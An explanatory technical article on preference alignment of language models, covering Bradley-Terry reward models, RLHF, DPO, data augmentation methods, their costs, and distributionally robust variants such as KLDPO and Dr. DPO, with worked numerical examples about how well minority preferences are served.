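# Robust training for preference alignment: what retraining costs and how far it reaches individual preferences

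## How preference training works and whose preferences it misses

Preference alignment is a late stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards the answers that people say they prefer. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and usually it has also learned to imitate example answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It can answer the same request in many ways, some curt, some long, some careless. Preference alignment makes some of those answers more likely than others, based on comparisons that people have made. How well the finished model serves people with unusual tastes depends partly on who made the comparisons.

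Developers can apply two remedies during training. They can add preference data that cover more tastes (data augmentation), or they can train the model to do well under the worst plausible change in the data (distributionally robust optimization, or DRO). One objection is that both require expensive retraining and still leave some people out.

### From a preference pair to a trained policy

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person preferred. Suppose the prompt is a question about how vaccines work. Response A is a page long, response B is three sentences long, and the annotator picks A. The label holds only one bit of information, so it does not record how much better A seemed or why.

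To learn from thousands of such choices, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score, its reward, and the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

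Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If $y_1$ has a reward of 2 and $y_2$ a reward of 1, people choose $y_1$ about 73% of the time.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build it from the language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. With the rewards above, the annotator's choice of A gives a loss of 0.31. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have raised B's score relative to A's.

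Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work as a stand-in for the annotators. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They fine-tuned the model on written demonstrations, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the rewards of the model's own responses. The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, because it is in effect a rule for choosing responses. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

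$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift into kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained to score, where a high reward is weak evidence that the text is good.

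Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Run backwards, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses differences between rewards, so that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

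$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

For the vaccine pair, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, and that both responses are 200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Now suppose training makes every token of A 5% more probable and every token of B 5% less probable. These changes multiply along the response, so the two logarithms become about 9.8 and −10.3. Their difference times 0.1 is 2.0, and the loss falls to 0.13. If a second annotator preferred B, the same policy would have a loss of 2.13 on that person's label, about three times its value before training.

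### Why pooled labels favour common tastes

Both annotators' labels normally go into one dataset without their names. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A and 20% prefer B. The DPO loss on this pair is lowest when $\sigma$ gives 0.8, which happens when the bracketed difference is $\log 4$, about 1.39. Dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ and undoing the logarithm gives $4^{10}$, so a policy that started from even odds and fitted these labels exactly would favour A by roughly a million to one. At $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the odds would be 16 to one. Real training stops well short of an exact fit and covers many prompts at once. Still, the calculation shows that the method is not designed to give the minority's answer a fifth of the time.

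Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing name an instance of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that when there is hidden context, the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that annotators compare randomly chosen pairs, data are unlimited and the reward model can take any form. They give the example of a chatbot for college applicants whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather see other information than details of the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal.

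A voting rule of this kind limits how much a strong objection can count, because an outraged user still has only one vote. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of users slightly prefer one response, with a reward of 1 against 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive. The average reward favours the inoffensive response, but DPO favours the offensive one because it wins most of the labelled comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward difference of 0.5 leads the larger group to choose the offensive response about 62% of the time, so it wins 56% of all comparisons even if everyone in the smaller group always votes against it.

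More comparisons of the same kind would not necessarily help. When subgroups differ systematically and nobody has recorded who belongs to which, it can be impossible to separate their preferences using binary comparisons, according to work by Chidambaram and co-authors reviewed in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026).

The effect appears in training runs as well as in proofs. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, through DPO training on data with conflicting preferences. It measured the reward margin, which is how much the model's implied reward for the preferred response exceeds that for the rejected one. The margin rose for majority preferences, but for minority preferences it was negative and kept falling. Both models are old, but they were trained with the same loss described above.

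Preference training also depends on who the annotators are. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and acknowledged that this group did not represent the people who would use the model. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, only one person labelled most of the comparisons, so the data for those comparisons doesn't show where a second person would have disagreed.

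### Preference vectors and the coverage gap

Measuring how far a user's preferences lie from the training data requires a way to write those preferences down. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a preference vector, which lists a weight for each attribute of a response, scaled so that the squares of the weights sum to one. With two attributes, helpfulness and verbosity, the vector is $v = (v_h, v_v)$, and a response with scores $r_h$ and $r_v$ is worth $v_h r_h + v_v r_v$ to that user. Suppose the long vaccine answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and the short one scores 60 and 30. A user who cares only about helpfulness, with $v = (1, 0)$, values the answers at 70 and 60 and prefers the long one. A user who also dislikes length, with $v = (0.8, -0.6)$, values them at 20 and 30 and prefers the short one.

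Two weights of this kind define a direction on a circle, so a single angle can describe them. An angle of 0° represents pure helpfulness, while positive angles represent a preference for longer responses and negative angles a preference for shorter ones. The second user's angle is about −37°.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, build their definition of the preference coverage gap on this picture. Let $\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{user}}$ be all possible preference directions, $\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{train}}$ the directions used in training, and $\mathcal{N}_\epsilon(\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{train}})$ every direction within a distance $\epsilon$ of a training direction. The gap is what remains:

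$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{user}} \setminus \mathcal{N}_\epsilon(\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{train}})$$

Wang and colleagues trained a model that takes the preference vector as part of its prompt, using only directions from −45° to 0°. Mao and colleagues tested it on eight directions between 10° and 45°, on the side for users who want longer answers. Seven of the eight lie in the gap if $\epsilon$ is 10°, with the one at 10° on its edge, but only five do if $\epsilon$ is 20°. The size of the gap therefore depends on $\epsilon$, which the definition doesn't specify. Choosing it well would require knowing how quickly a model's answers get worse as a user's preferences move away from the training directions.

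Wang and colleagues left this gap on purpose, not for lack of annotators. They excluded the positive angles because helpfulness and verbosity tend to rise together, and they saw no need to reward length as well. Other gaps will be harder to close. A preference vector can only describe attributes that someone has scored, so a user who cares about an unscored attribute, such as regional idiom, has no position on the circle. The definition also treats all directions alike, including those that favor unhelpful answers, which perhaps nobody wants. The size of a gap therefore may not reflect how many users fall within it.

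It also applies most directly to models trained with explicit preference vectors. Ordinary DPO data don't include these vectors, so anyone who wants to draw the gap for a model trained on such data must first infer the annotators' preferences.

### What "robust" can mean

Papers on preference training use the word "robust" for at least three properties. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) write the process that generates the data as the product of a distribution of prompts, a distribution of responses to them, and a distribution of labels given both. The meanings of "robust" differ in which of these distributions goes wrong.

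A preference pair is mislabelled when its label misreports what the annotator preferred, for instance because of fatigue or a slip. *PORT* (2026) reviews several variants of DPO designed to be robust to such errors, including conservative DPO, which reduces the influence of labels that may have been flipped. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) derives a bound for datasets whose examples are poorly separated, in which the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2q)^2$, where $q$ is the share of flipped labels. Based on that factor alone, a dataset with 10% of its labels flipped requires about 1.6 times as many pairs as clean data, and one with 40% flipped requires 25 times as many.

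Robustness to new prompts means handling requests unlike those in training when users' tastes stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues saw some of it in InstructGPT, which could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. A policy may also start to write responses unlike any text the reward model was trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this problem separately from annotators' mistakes and from real differences in taste.

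Robustness to people with different preferences is the property that matters for the coverage gap. A preference shift occurs when users like something different from what the annotators liked, even if the prompts are identical and the labels accurately record the annotators' preferences. Xu and colleagues attribute such shifts to region, demography, language and changing social trends.

Sincere disagreement between annotators can look the same as label noise in the data. If nine annotators prefer the long answer and one prefers the short one, the tenth label may be a slip or a sincere minority taste, and the dataset doesn't show which. A correction that discounts unexpected labels will discount minority preferences along with the mistakes, so a method can become more robust to noise while serving unusual users worse. Some methods deliberately treat the two together. *Lightweight Robust Direct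 Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against both noise and shifts in the preference labels, and assumes that the prompts and responses are reliable. A claim that a method is "robust" needs checking against the test behind it, because a test with randomly flipped labels doesn't show how the method treats people who disagree.

### The claim about retraining

Mao and colleagues grant that training-time remedies such as data augmentation and DRO are effective, citing the work of Xu and colleagues as an example. But they object that these approaches often need "costly retraining cycles" and that the resulting models may still not serve the "full spectrum" of what individual users want.

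The objection serves to motivate the paper's own method, which selects among several sampled responses without changing the model's weights. The paper gives no cost figure for retraining. Its experiments compare the method with simpler repeated sampling from the same models and include no model trained with augmented data or DRO, so the results cannot show that retraining costs too much or reaches too few people. The objection could still be right, and its hedges ("often", "may") make it hard to refute with a single success. It is best read as a plausible hypothesis that the paper did not test.

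It also combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is how much annotation and computing time the methods need beyond the preference training that a developer would have done anyway. The second is whether the training must be repeated whenever a new user arrives or tastes change. "Cycles" suggests that it must, but a model like that of Wang and colleagues, which reads the preference vector from its prompt, needs no new training for a user whose direction it already handles well. The third is whose preferences the methods still miss. Accuracy on fresh pairs from the same annotators cannot answer this, because it does not measure how well the methods work for people whose preferences those annotators do not share.

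## Adding preference data: methods, results and the cost of the data

In data augmentation, a developer makes new preference pairs from existing ones, by a fixed rule or with a language model, and trains on the old and new pairs together. Some methods teach a reward model to ignore features that shouldn't affect its scores, such as response length. Others are meant to represent people who disagree, and only these are directly relevant to the preference coverage gap.

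### Pairs that break shortcuts

Reward models often learn to favor features that accompany good answers without making them good. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred response was the longer one in around 60% of their training pairs, so a model could get about 60% of those pairs right by always choosing the longer response. Ordinary training struggles to correct this because both responses in a pair always address the prompt, so the model never sees a long, tidy answer to a different prompt.

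The remedy needs no new text. Shuffling the dataset twice gives each prompt four responses borrowed from other prompts, alongside its own two, and a rule labels the new pairs. Each of the prompt's own responses beats each borrowed one, which gives eight new pairs, and any two borrowed responses tie, which gives six more. For example, a question about how vaccines work might borrow a long, bulleted essay on tax law. The three-sentence answer about vaccines wins, so length and bullet points appear in the losing response and no longer predict the label. The rule assumes that even a response the annotator rejected is an acceptable answer to its own prompt.

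Generating fourteen new pairs for each of the 700,000 originals produces almost ten million, most of them too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. Together, the kept pairs and the originals came to 2.4 million examples.

Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on these examples, starting from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. It scored 84.15% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, compared with 80.61% without augmentation. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57%, while accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. They then used each reward model to label data for DPO. The policy trained on the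 augmented model's labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.49% against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval-2 benchmark, compared with 33.46% for the other policy, and its responses were 29% shorter on average.

They also planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. When the two reward models later chose among sampled responses, the augmented model picked responses that began with that phrase less often than the other model did.

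*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write new responses. The model names five attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites existing responses to change one attribute and as little else as possible. Crome labels improved versions as better than the original and degraded versions as worse. It also moves pairs of responses to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, much as RRM does.

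The Crome experiments tested both methods, training on about 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, which were labelled by an AI model rather than by people. With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base, Crome scored 87.84% on RewardBench, RRM 82.54%, and a reward model without augmentation 81.22%. These are averages over three training runs, which varied little. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome scored 74.02%, slightly below the 74.55% of the model without augmentation. The augmentation made the model more robust but no better at predicting UltraFeedback's labels.

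*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of irrelevant features and Crome as strengthening that of relevant ones. Both methods require someone to decide what is relevant, and people with different tastes would decide differently. Crome's causal model assumes that the relationship between an answer's quality attributes and its reward stays the same whoever does the labelling. This is reasonable for factuality, but for matters of taste it rules out the disagreement that creates the coverage gap.

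RRM has a related limit because it treats any feature whose appeal doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact, including brevity for a person who always wants short answers. This person may still benefit, because the model stops rewarding padding, but the model doesn't learn that one user wants three sentences and another wants a page. RewardBench couldn't detect whether a model had learned this, since each of its pairs has a single correct winner.

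### Paraphrased and transformed inputs

A reward model's scores can also change when the meaning of a response stays the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors, and quotation marks around the text. For mathematics questions, swapping the formats in which the right and wrong responses stated their final answers could alone cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

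To train a steadier model, they had Llama-3-70B-instruct paraphrase each response in the ratings released with *HelpSteer2* (2024), and compared two ways of using the results. Plain augmentation adds each paraphrase as another example with the original's score. The alternative penalizes the model for scoring the two versions differently:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

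Here $s$ is the score from the dataset, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase of $y$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, set to 10. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy on the original test pairs, followed by the percentage accuracy after the transformations.

| Test category | Standard training | Paraphrases added | Similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
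| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

Adding the paraphrases as ordinary data helped little. Accuracy on transformed inputs rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points in three categories and fell in the fourth, safety, while accuracy on the original inputs fell in all four. Training with the penalty on the same paraphrases raised accuracy on transformed inputs by 3.2 to 4.3 points outside safety, but lowered accuracy on the original inputs somewhat more. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety lagged because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. When they used the reward model trained with the penalty to choose responses or train on them, an AI judge preferred the results to those of the standard model in up to 59% of comparisons.

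These gains are in robustness to noisy input. Training on paraphrases teaches a model to give little weight to wording, which is appropriate for errors such as a misplaced comma but may not be for a user who wants plain words or a regional idiom. A paraphrase can change either of these and still keep the original's score, so the model learns to ignore that user's preference.

### Simulated disagreement

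The surest way to find out how much people disagree about a pair is to ask several of them. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, considered this the gold standard but judged it too expensive for existing datasets, so they asked a language model. For each training pair, Llama-3 70B Instruct gave ten judgments, with enough randomness in its sampling to imitate a varied group of annotators. If $k$ of the $n$ judgments favour one response, the pair gets a margin of

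$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

and the reward model's loss becomes $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the responses that the human annotator preferred and rejected. A 10–0 split gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 split 0.6, and an even split 0. When the preferred response already leads by one point of reward, the loss is 0.69 for a unanimous pair and 0.31 for an evenly split one. Training therefore pushes the two scores further apart when the simulated judges agree.

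The formula gives the same margin whichever response most of the judges prefer. If eight of the ten prefer the response that the human annotator rejected, the margin is still 0.6, and training still pushes the model towards the human's choice. The synthetic judgments adjust the strength of that push but never reverse its direction.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would choose each response, and the reward model was scored on how well its predictions correlated with their average estimate. On the 106 pairs where the prompt allowed several good answers, the correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626. That gain is roughly the size of the standard error, about 0.06, although testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than that suggests. On the 44 pairs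 with a single correct answer, the correlation barely changed. The improvement was larger on the two datasets absent from training, from 0.377 to 0.488, but those contributed only 50 pairs.

Unlike RewardBench accuracy, this result concerns differences between people, but only in aggregate. A reward model that correctly predicts a 70–30 split indicates that three in ten users will be unhappy with the popular answer, but not which ones. The 70–30 figure is itself three annotators' estimate of what other people would want.

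Simulated personas are meant to supply the missing annotator identities. A developer writes a short description of an imagined person, such as a retired nurse who dislikes jargon, and asks a language model to choose as that person would. Each label is then paired with that persona's description, so conflicting labels need not be treated as noise. A policy that takes the description as input can learn different answers for different people.

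That helps real users if the simulated people disagree in the same places as real ones. Random sampling from one model mainly measures the model's uncertainty. If the model strongly favours the long vaccine answer, it may return ten votes for that answer even when four people in ten would choose the short one. A persona adds information, but the model still has to predict how the nurse's dislike of jargon would affect her choice between two answers, and its prediction may reflect a stereotype. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models capture the variety of preferences better than individual annotators do, and warn that synthetic labels may misrepresent groups of users. The risk is greatest for people about whom the model has learned little, who are also likely to be missing from the original data.

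The developer could check the simulation fairly directly by having several real people from each described group label a few hundred pairs, then comparing how they split on each pair with how their simulated counterparts split. Matching the overall average wouldn't be enough, because a simulation can do that and still place the disagreements on the wrong pairs.

### Training on many preference vectors

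All the reward models above give a response the same score whoever is asking. Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), a method from Wang and colleagues, instead takes the user's preference as an input. They began with a reward model that predicts a separate score for each attribute of a response. Its training data came from UltraFeedback and *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset in which people rated about 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

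The policy then trains in rounds. In each round, the developer draws prompts and preference vectors at random, and the policy generates several responses for each combination. The reward model scores each response's attributes, and the preference vector combines those scores into one number. The best response for each combination joins a training set with its prompt and vector, and the policy learns to produce that response when given both. The next round repeats the process with the improved policy.

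In the earlier vaccine example, the long answer is preferred under the vector $(1, 0)$ and the short one under $(0.8, -0.6)$. Each label enters training with its own vector, so the two don't contradict each other as they would in a pooled dataset. The second user's label is calculated from the attribute scores, without asking the user. One set of ratings can therefore produce training examples for any number of preference vectors.

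Wang and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and report that users could control the trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity while the model stayed competitive with DPO. Of the augmentation methods covered here, this comes closest to addressing the coverage gap, although it covered only two attributes and drew its vectors from a 45° range, an eighth of the circle. Mao and colleagues note that training directions often come from a constrained range. Sampling from a wider range would have been easy, but it is harder to know whether the policy could write good answers for the added directions and whether the reward model's scores would be informative there.

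SteerLM, an earlier method, also puts preferences in the prompt, but as target ratings instead of weights. In the procedure *HelpSteer* describes, a model first learns to predict attribute ratings from examples rated by people, then annotates a collection of prompts and responses. The language model trains on that collection with each response's ratings written into the prompt. Responses don't have to be preferred over others to be useful for training, because even a rambling answer shows the model what text with its ratings looks like. A user can later request, say, high helpfulness and low verbosity.

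A request of this kind may be impossible to satisfy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a very helpful but extremely short summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, and argue that SteerLM may respond unpredictably when the requested ratings don't fit the prompt. A preference vector avoids this problem by targeting the best trade-off among the answers the model can write. But a weight on verbosity always favours either more or less of it, so a preference vector, unlike a target rating, can't specify a length of about a hundred words.

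*HelpSteer2* adds that the original SteerLM has no explicit step to make responses match the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the trained model and uses them in further training to bring its outputs closer to the requested ratings. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM moved far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned its text very low probability. That version differed from the original in several ways, so the result is weak evidence against SteerLM itself. SteerLM is still often used for comparison. For example, *Steerable by Design* (2026) trained a SteerLM-style baseline on 361,018 conversations with attribute levels in the prompt.

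### What the added data cost

The cost of augmentation depends mostly on who or what produces the text and the labels. RRM reuses existing responses and labels them with a rule, so it has no generation or annotation costs, but its filtering step requires a reward model to score about 4.9 million candidate pairs.

Crome generates about 600,000 rewritten pairs, roughly ten times the number it started with, plus about 60,000 ties. After filtering, the training set is about 3.5 times its original size, so around 150,000 of the 660,000 new pairs remain. The developer therefore pays to generate more than four pairs for each one kept. When Srivastava and colleagues generated the pairs with Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open-weights model, instead of Gemini, accuracy on the transformed inputs of reWordBench fell from 72.71% to 67.90%, which was still above RRM's 64.68%.

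Collecting ten simulated judgments per pair, as in *Beyond the Binary*, would take 600,000 short model calls for a dataset the size of UltraFeedback. Five human ratings for each of HelpSteer's 37,000 responses add up to 185,000 ratings, not counting any second opinions.

If we assume a model call costs between a tenth of a cent and one cent, 600,000 calls cost between $600 and $6,000. If we assume a human label costs 50 cents, ten labels for each of 60,000 pairs cost $300,000. Actual prices vary with the length of the responses and the skill of the annotators, and expert labels can cost far more, but the gap is wide enough to explain why Padmakumar and colleagues settled for synthetic judgments.

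Synthetic labels, however, are predictions that need checking, while labels from people whose tastes were missing are direct evidence of those tastes. The check described above, with ten people labelling each of 500 pairs, would cost $2,500 at the same assumed price, much less than relabelling everything. It would show whether the cheaper labels were worth having.

The added data takes resources to generate, and it also lengthens each training run, because both RRM and Crome make the training set about 3.5 times larger.

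### How many preferences need data?

The number of preference pairs needed to cover every possible user profile grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If users can differ on five attributes, each with five levels of importance, there are $5^5$, or 3,125, possible profiles. At 100 preference pairs per profile, full coverage needs 312,500 pairs, fewer than Liu and colleagues started with. With ten attributes, there are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, profiles, and full coverage needs almost a billion pairs.

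When preferences are represented as vectors, the number of training directions needed also grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If each direction serves everyone within 10° of it, 18 evenly spaced directions cover the whole circle for two attributes. For more attributes, dividing the surface area of a higher-dimensional sphere by the area each direction covers shows that five attributes need at least 5,800 directions and ten need more than 50 million. Narrowing the range of preferences reduces these numbers, but the growth is still exponential.

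No developer would collect data this way, and existing methods don't. The attribute predictor described in *HelpSteer* learned nine attributes. Five levels of each would give almost two million combinations, but the language model saw only about 50,000 examples in each pass through its training data, so at least 97% of the combinations must have been absent. SteerLM and DPA both rely on the model to generalize from the combinations it has seen. Coverage therefore depends on how far the model can generalize, which counting profiles does not measure.

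Real preferences may also vary along far fewer dimensions than the number of attributes suggests. Someone who dislikes long answers may dislike elaborate formatting and repeated caveats too, in which case one number describes all three. If ten attributes reduced to two independent dimensions, 18 directions spaced 10° apart would again be enough. Research on low-dimensional models of users gives this idea some support.

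Evidence that a few dimensions can describe people's preferences has to come from people's choices, not from the responses. Helpfulness and verbosity rise together in the data that Wang and colleagues used, yet some users want one without the other. A small number of dimensions can also describe most people well but miss a preference that matters a great deal to a few. If one user in a hundred needs answers that work with a screen reader, that need accounts for very little of the variation in preferences, and a model with two dimensions would probably omit it. Adding more preference pairs along the two main dimensions would not help that user.

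## Training against a worst-case shift in the data

Adding data works when a developer knows which preferences are missing and can collect or simulate them. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) needs no new preference pairs. The developer assumes that data from future users will differ from the training data by at most a chosen amount, then trains the policy to perform as well as possible under the worst difference within that limit.

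### The worst-case objective

DPO minimises the average loss over $n$ labelled preference pairs, where $\ell(z_i;\theta)$, or $\ell_i$ for short, is the DPO loss on pair $z_i$ when the policy has parameters $\theta$. This average estimates the expected loss for people whose preferences follow the training distribution, $P_0$. For users whose preferences follow some other distribution $P$, the expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)]$, and the developer has no sample from $P$ to estimate it.

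DRO replaces the unknown $P$ with an uncertainty set, which contains every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the training data under some measure of distance $D$. The objective that Xu and colleagues apply to DPO is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\, D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The inner maximization finds the distribution in the set on which the current policy has the highest loss, and the outer minimization changes the policy to reduce that loss. With $\rho = 0$, the set contains only $P_0$, and the objective is ordinary DPO. If the users' distribution lies inside the set, their expected loss cannot exceed the inner maximum, but the objective gives no guarantee for distributions outside it.

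Suppose a dataset has four pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0, which average 0.65. If the set allows any reweighting of the four pairs, the worst case puts all the weight on the last one, and the loss is 2.0. A smaller radius gives a loss between 0.65 and 2.0. The choice of $D$ matters as much as the radius, because it determines whether the worst case can reweight whole pairs, alter their text or change only their labels.

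### KLDPO: more weight for badly fitted pairs

KLDPO, the simpler of the two algorithms that Xu and colleagues propose, measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In preference training this divergence usually keeps the policy near its reference model. Here it measures how far the weights on the pairs, $p_i$, have moved from the uniform value $1/n$. To find the worst weights, one maximises the weighted loss minus a charge of $\tau$ per unit of divergence:

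$$\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i \;-\; \tau \sum_i p_i \log(n\,p_i)$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights required to sum to one, gives $p_i \propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. Xu and colleagues write this as

$$p_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss. Subtracting the mean makes no difference to the final weights, because it cancels when they are rescaled. Each training step computes the losses, converts them to weights and lowers the weighted loss.

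For the four pairs above and $\tau = 1$, the unscaled weights are 0.64 for each of the first three and 3.86 for the last. After rescaling, the last pair has about 67% of the weight and the others 11% each, and the weighted loss is 1.40. The divergence of these weights from uniform is 0.39, so a radius of 0.39 would have produced the same weights.

The last pair has more influence on training than its 67% weight alone would give it. DPO already gives badly fitted pairs more influence, because its gradient contains the factor $1 - e^{-\ell}$, which is 0.18 at a loss of 0.2 and 0.86 at a loss of 2.0. If the pairs are otherwise alike, the last one contributes 61% of the gradient under ordinary DPO and 91% under KLDPO.

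A developer who runs KLDPO sets $\tau$ rather than the radius $\rho$, so the radius changes during training. At the start every loss is 0.69, so the weights are equal and the effective radius is zero. The radius grows as the losses spread out. A small $\tau$ can also make the method far more extreme than in the example. Xu and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.005 in their largest experiments. At 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 485 million times as much weight, so each step trains almost entirely on the worst-fitted pairs it processes.

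### A mistake or a minority preference

KLDPO treats a labelling mistake and a minority preference alike, because its formula depends only on the loss. The fourth pair gets 67% of the weight whether it comes from someone with an unusual taste for short answers or from an annotator who clicked the wrong button. This gives the unusual taste more influence, but it also makes the policy learn a mistake more thoroughly than it would under ordinary DPO.

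When people disagree about the same prompt, the reweighting also weakens the policy's preference for the majority answer. On the vaccine prompt, where 80% of annotators prefer the long answer, ordinary DPO fits best when $\sigma$ gives odds of 4 to 1. If the optimizer holds the weights fixed within each step, KLDPO settles where the odds equal $4^{\tau/(1+\tau)}$, which is 2 to 1 when $\tau = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that started from even odds would then favour the long answer by about a thousand to one, compared with about a million to one under ordinary DPO. With $\tau = 0.005$, it would favour the long answer by only 1.07 to one.

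The minority does better here because the policy learns less from the majority and stays closer to the reference model on contested prompts. The policy still doesn't learn who wants which answer. If the 20% of labels were all mistakes, staying closer to the reference model would make the policy worse.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted protection against labelling mistakes. Their method, Dr. DPO, also uses DRO and the KL divergence, and they describe it as "optimizing against the worst-case pairwise scenarios". Its formula does the opposite. The two losses are

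$$\text{KL worst case: } \; \tau \log \frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau} \qquad\quad \text{Dr. DPO: } \; -\beta' \log \frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$$

The minus signs reverse the weighting, so Dr. DPO gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$ and high-loss pairs count for less. With the default $\beta' = 1$, the fourth pair in the example gets 5% of the weight, and the other three get about 32% each. The plain average of the four losses is 0.65. The first formula gives 1.02 and the second gives 0.43, which is below the average, so Dr. DPO is training on a favourable version of the data.

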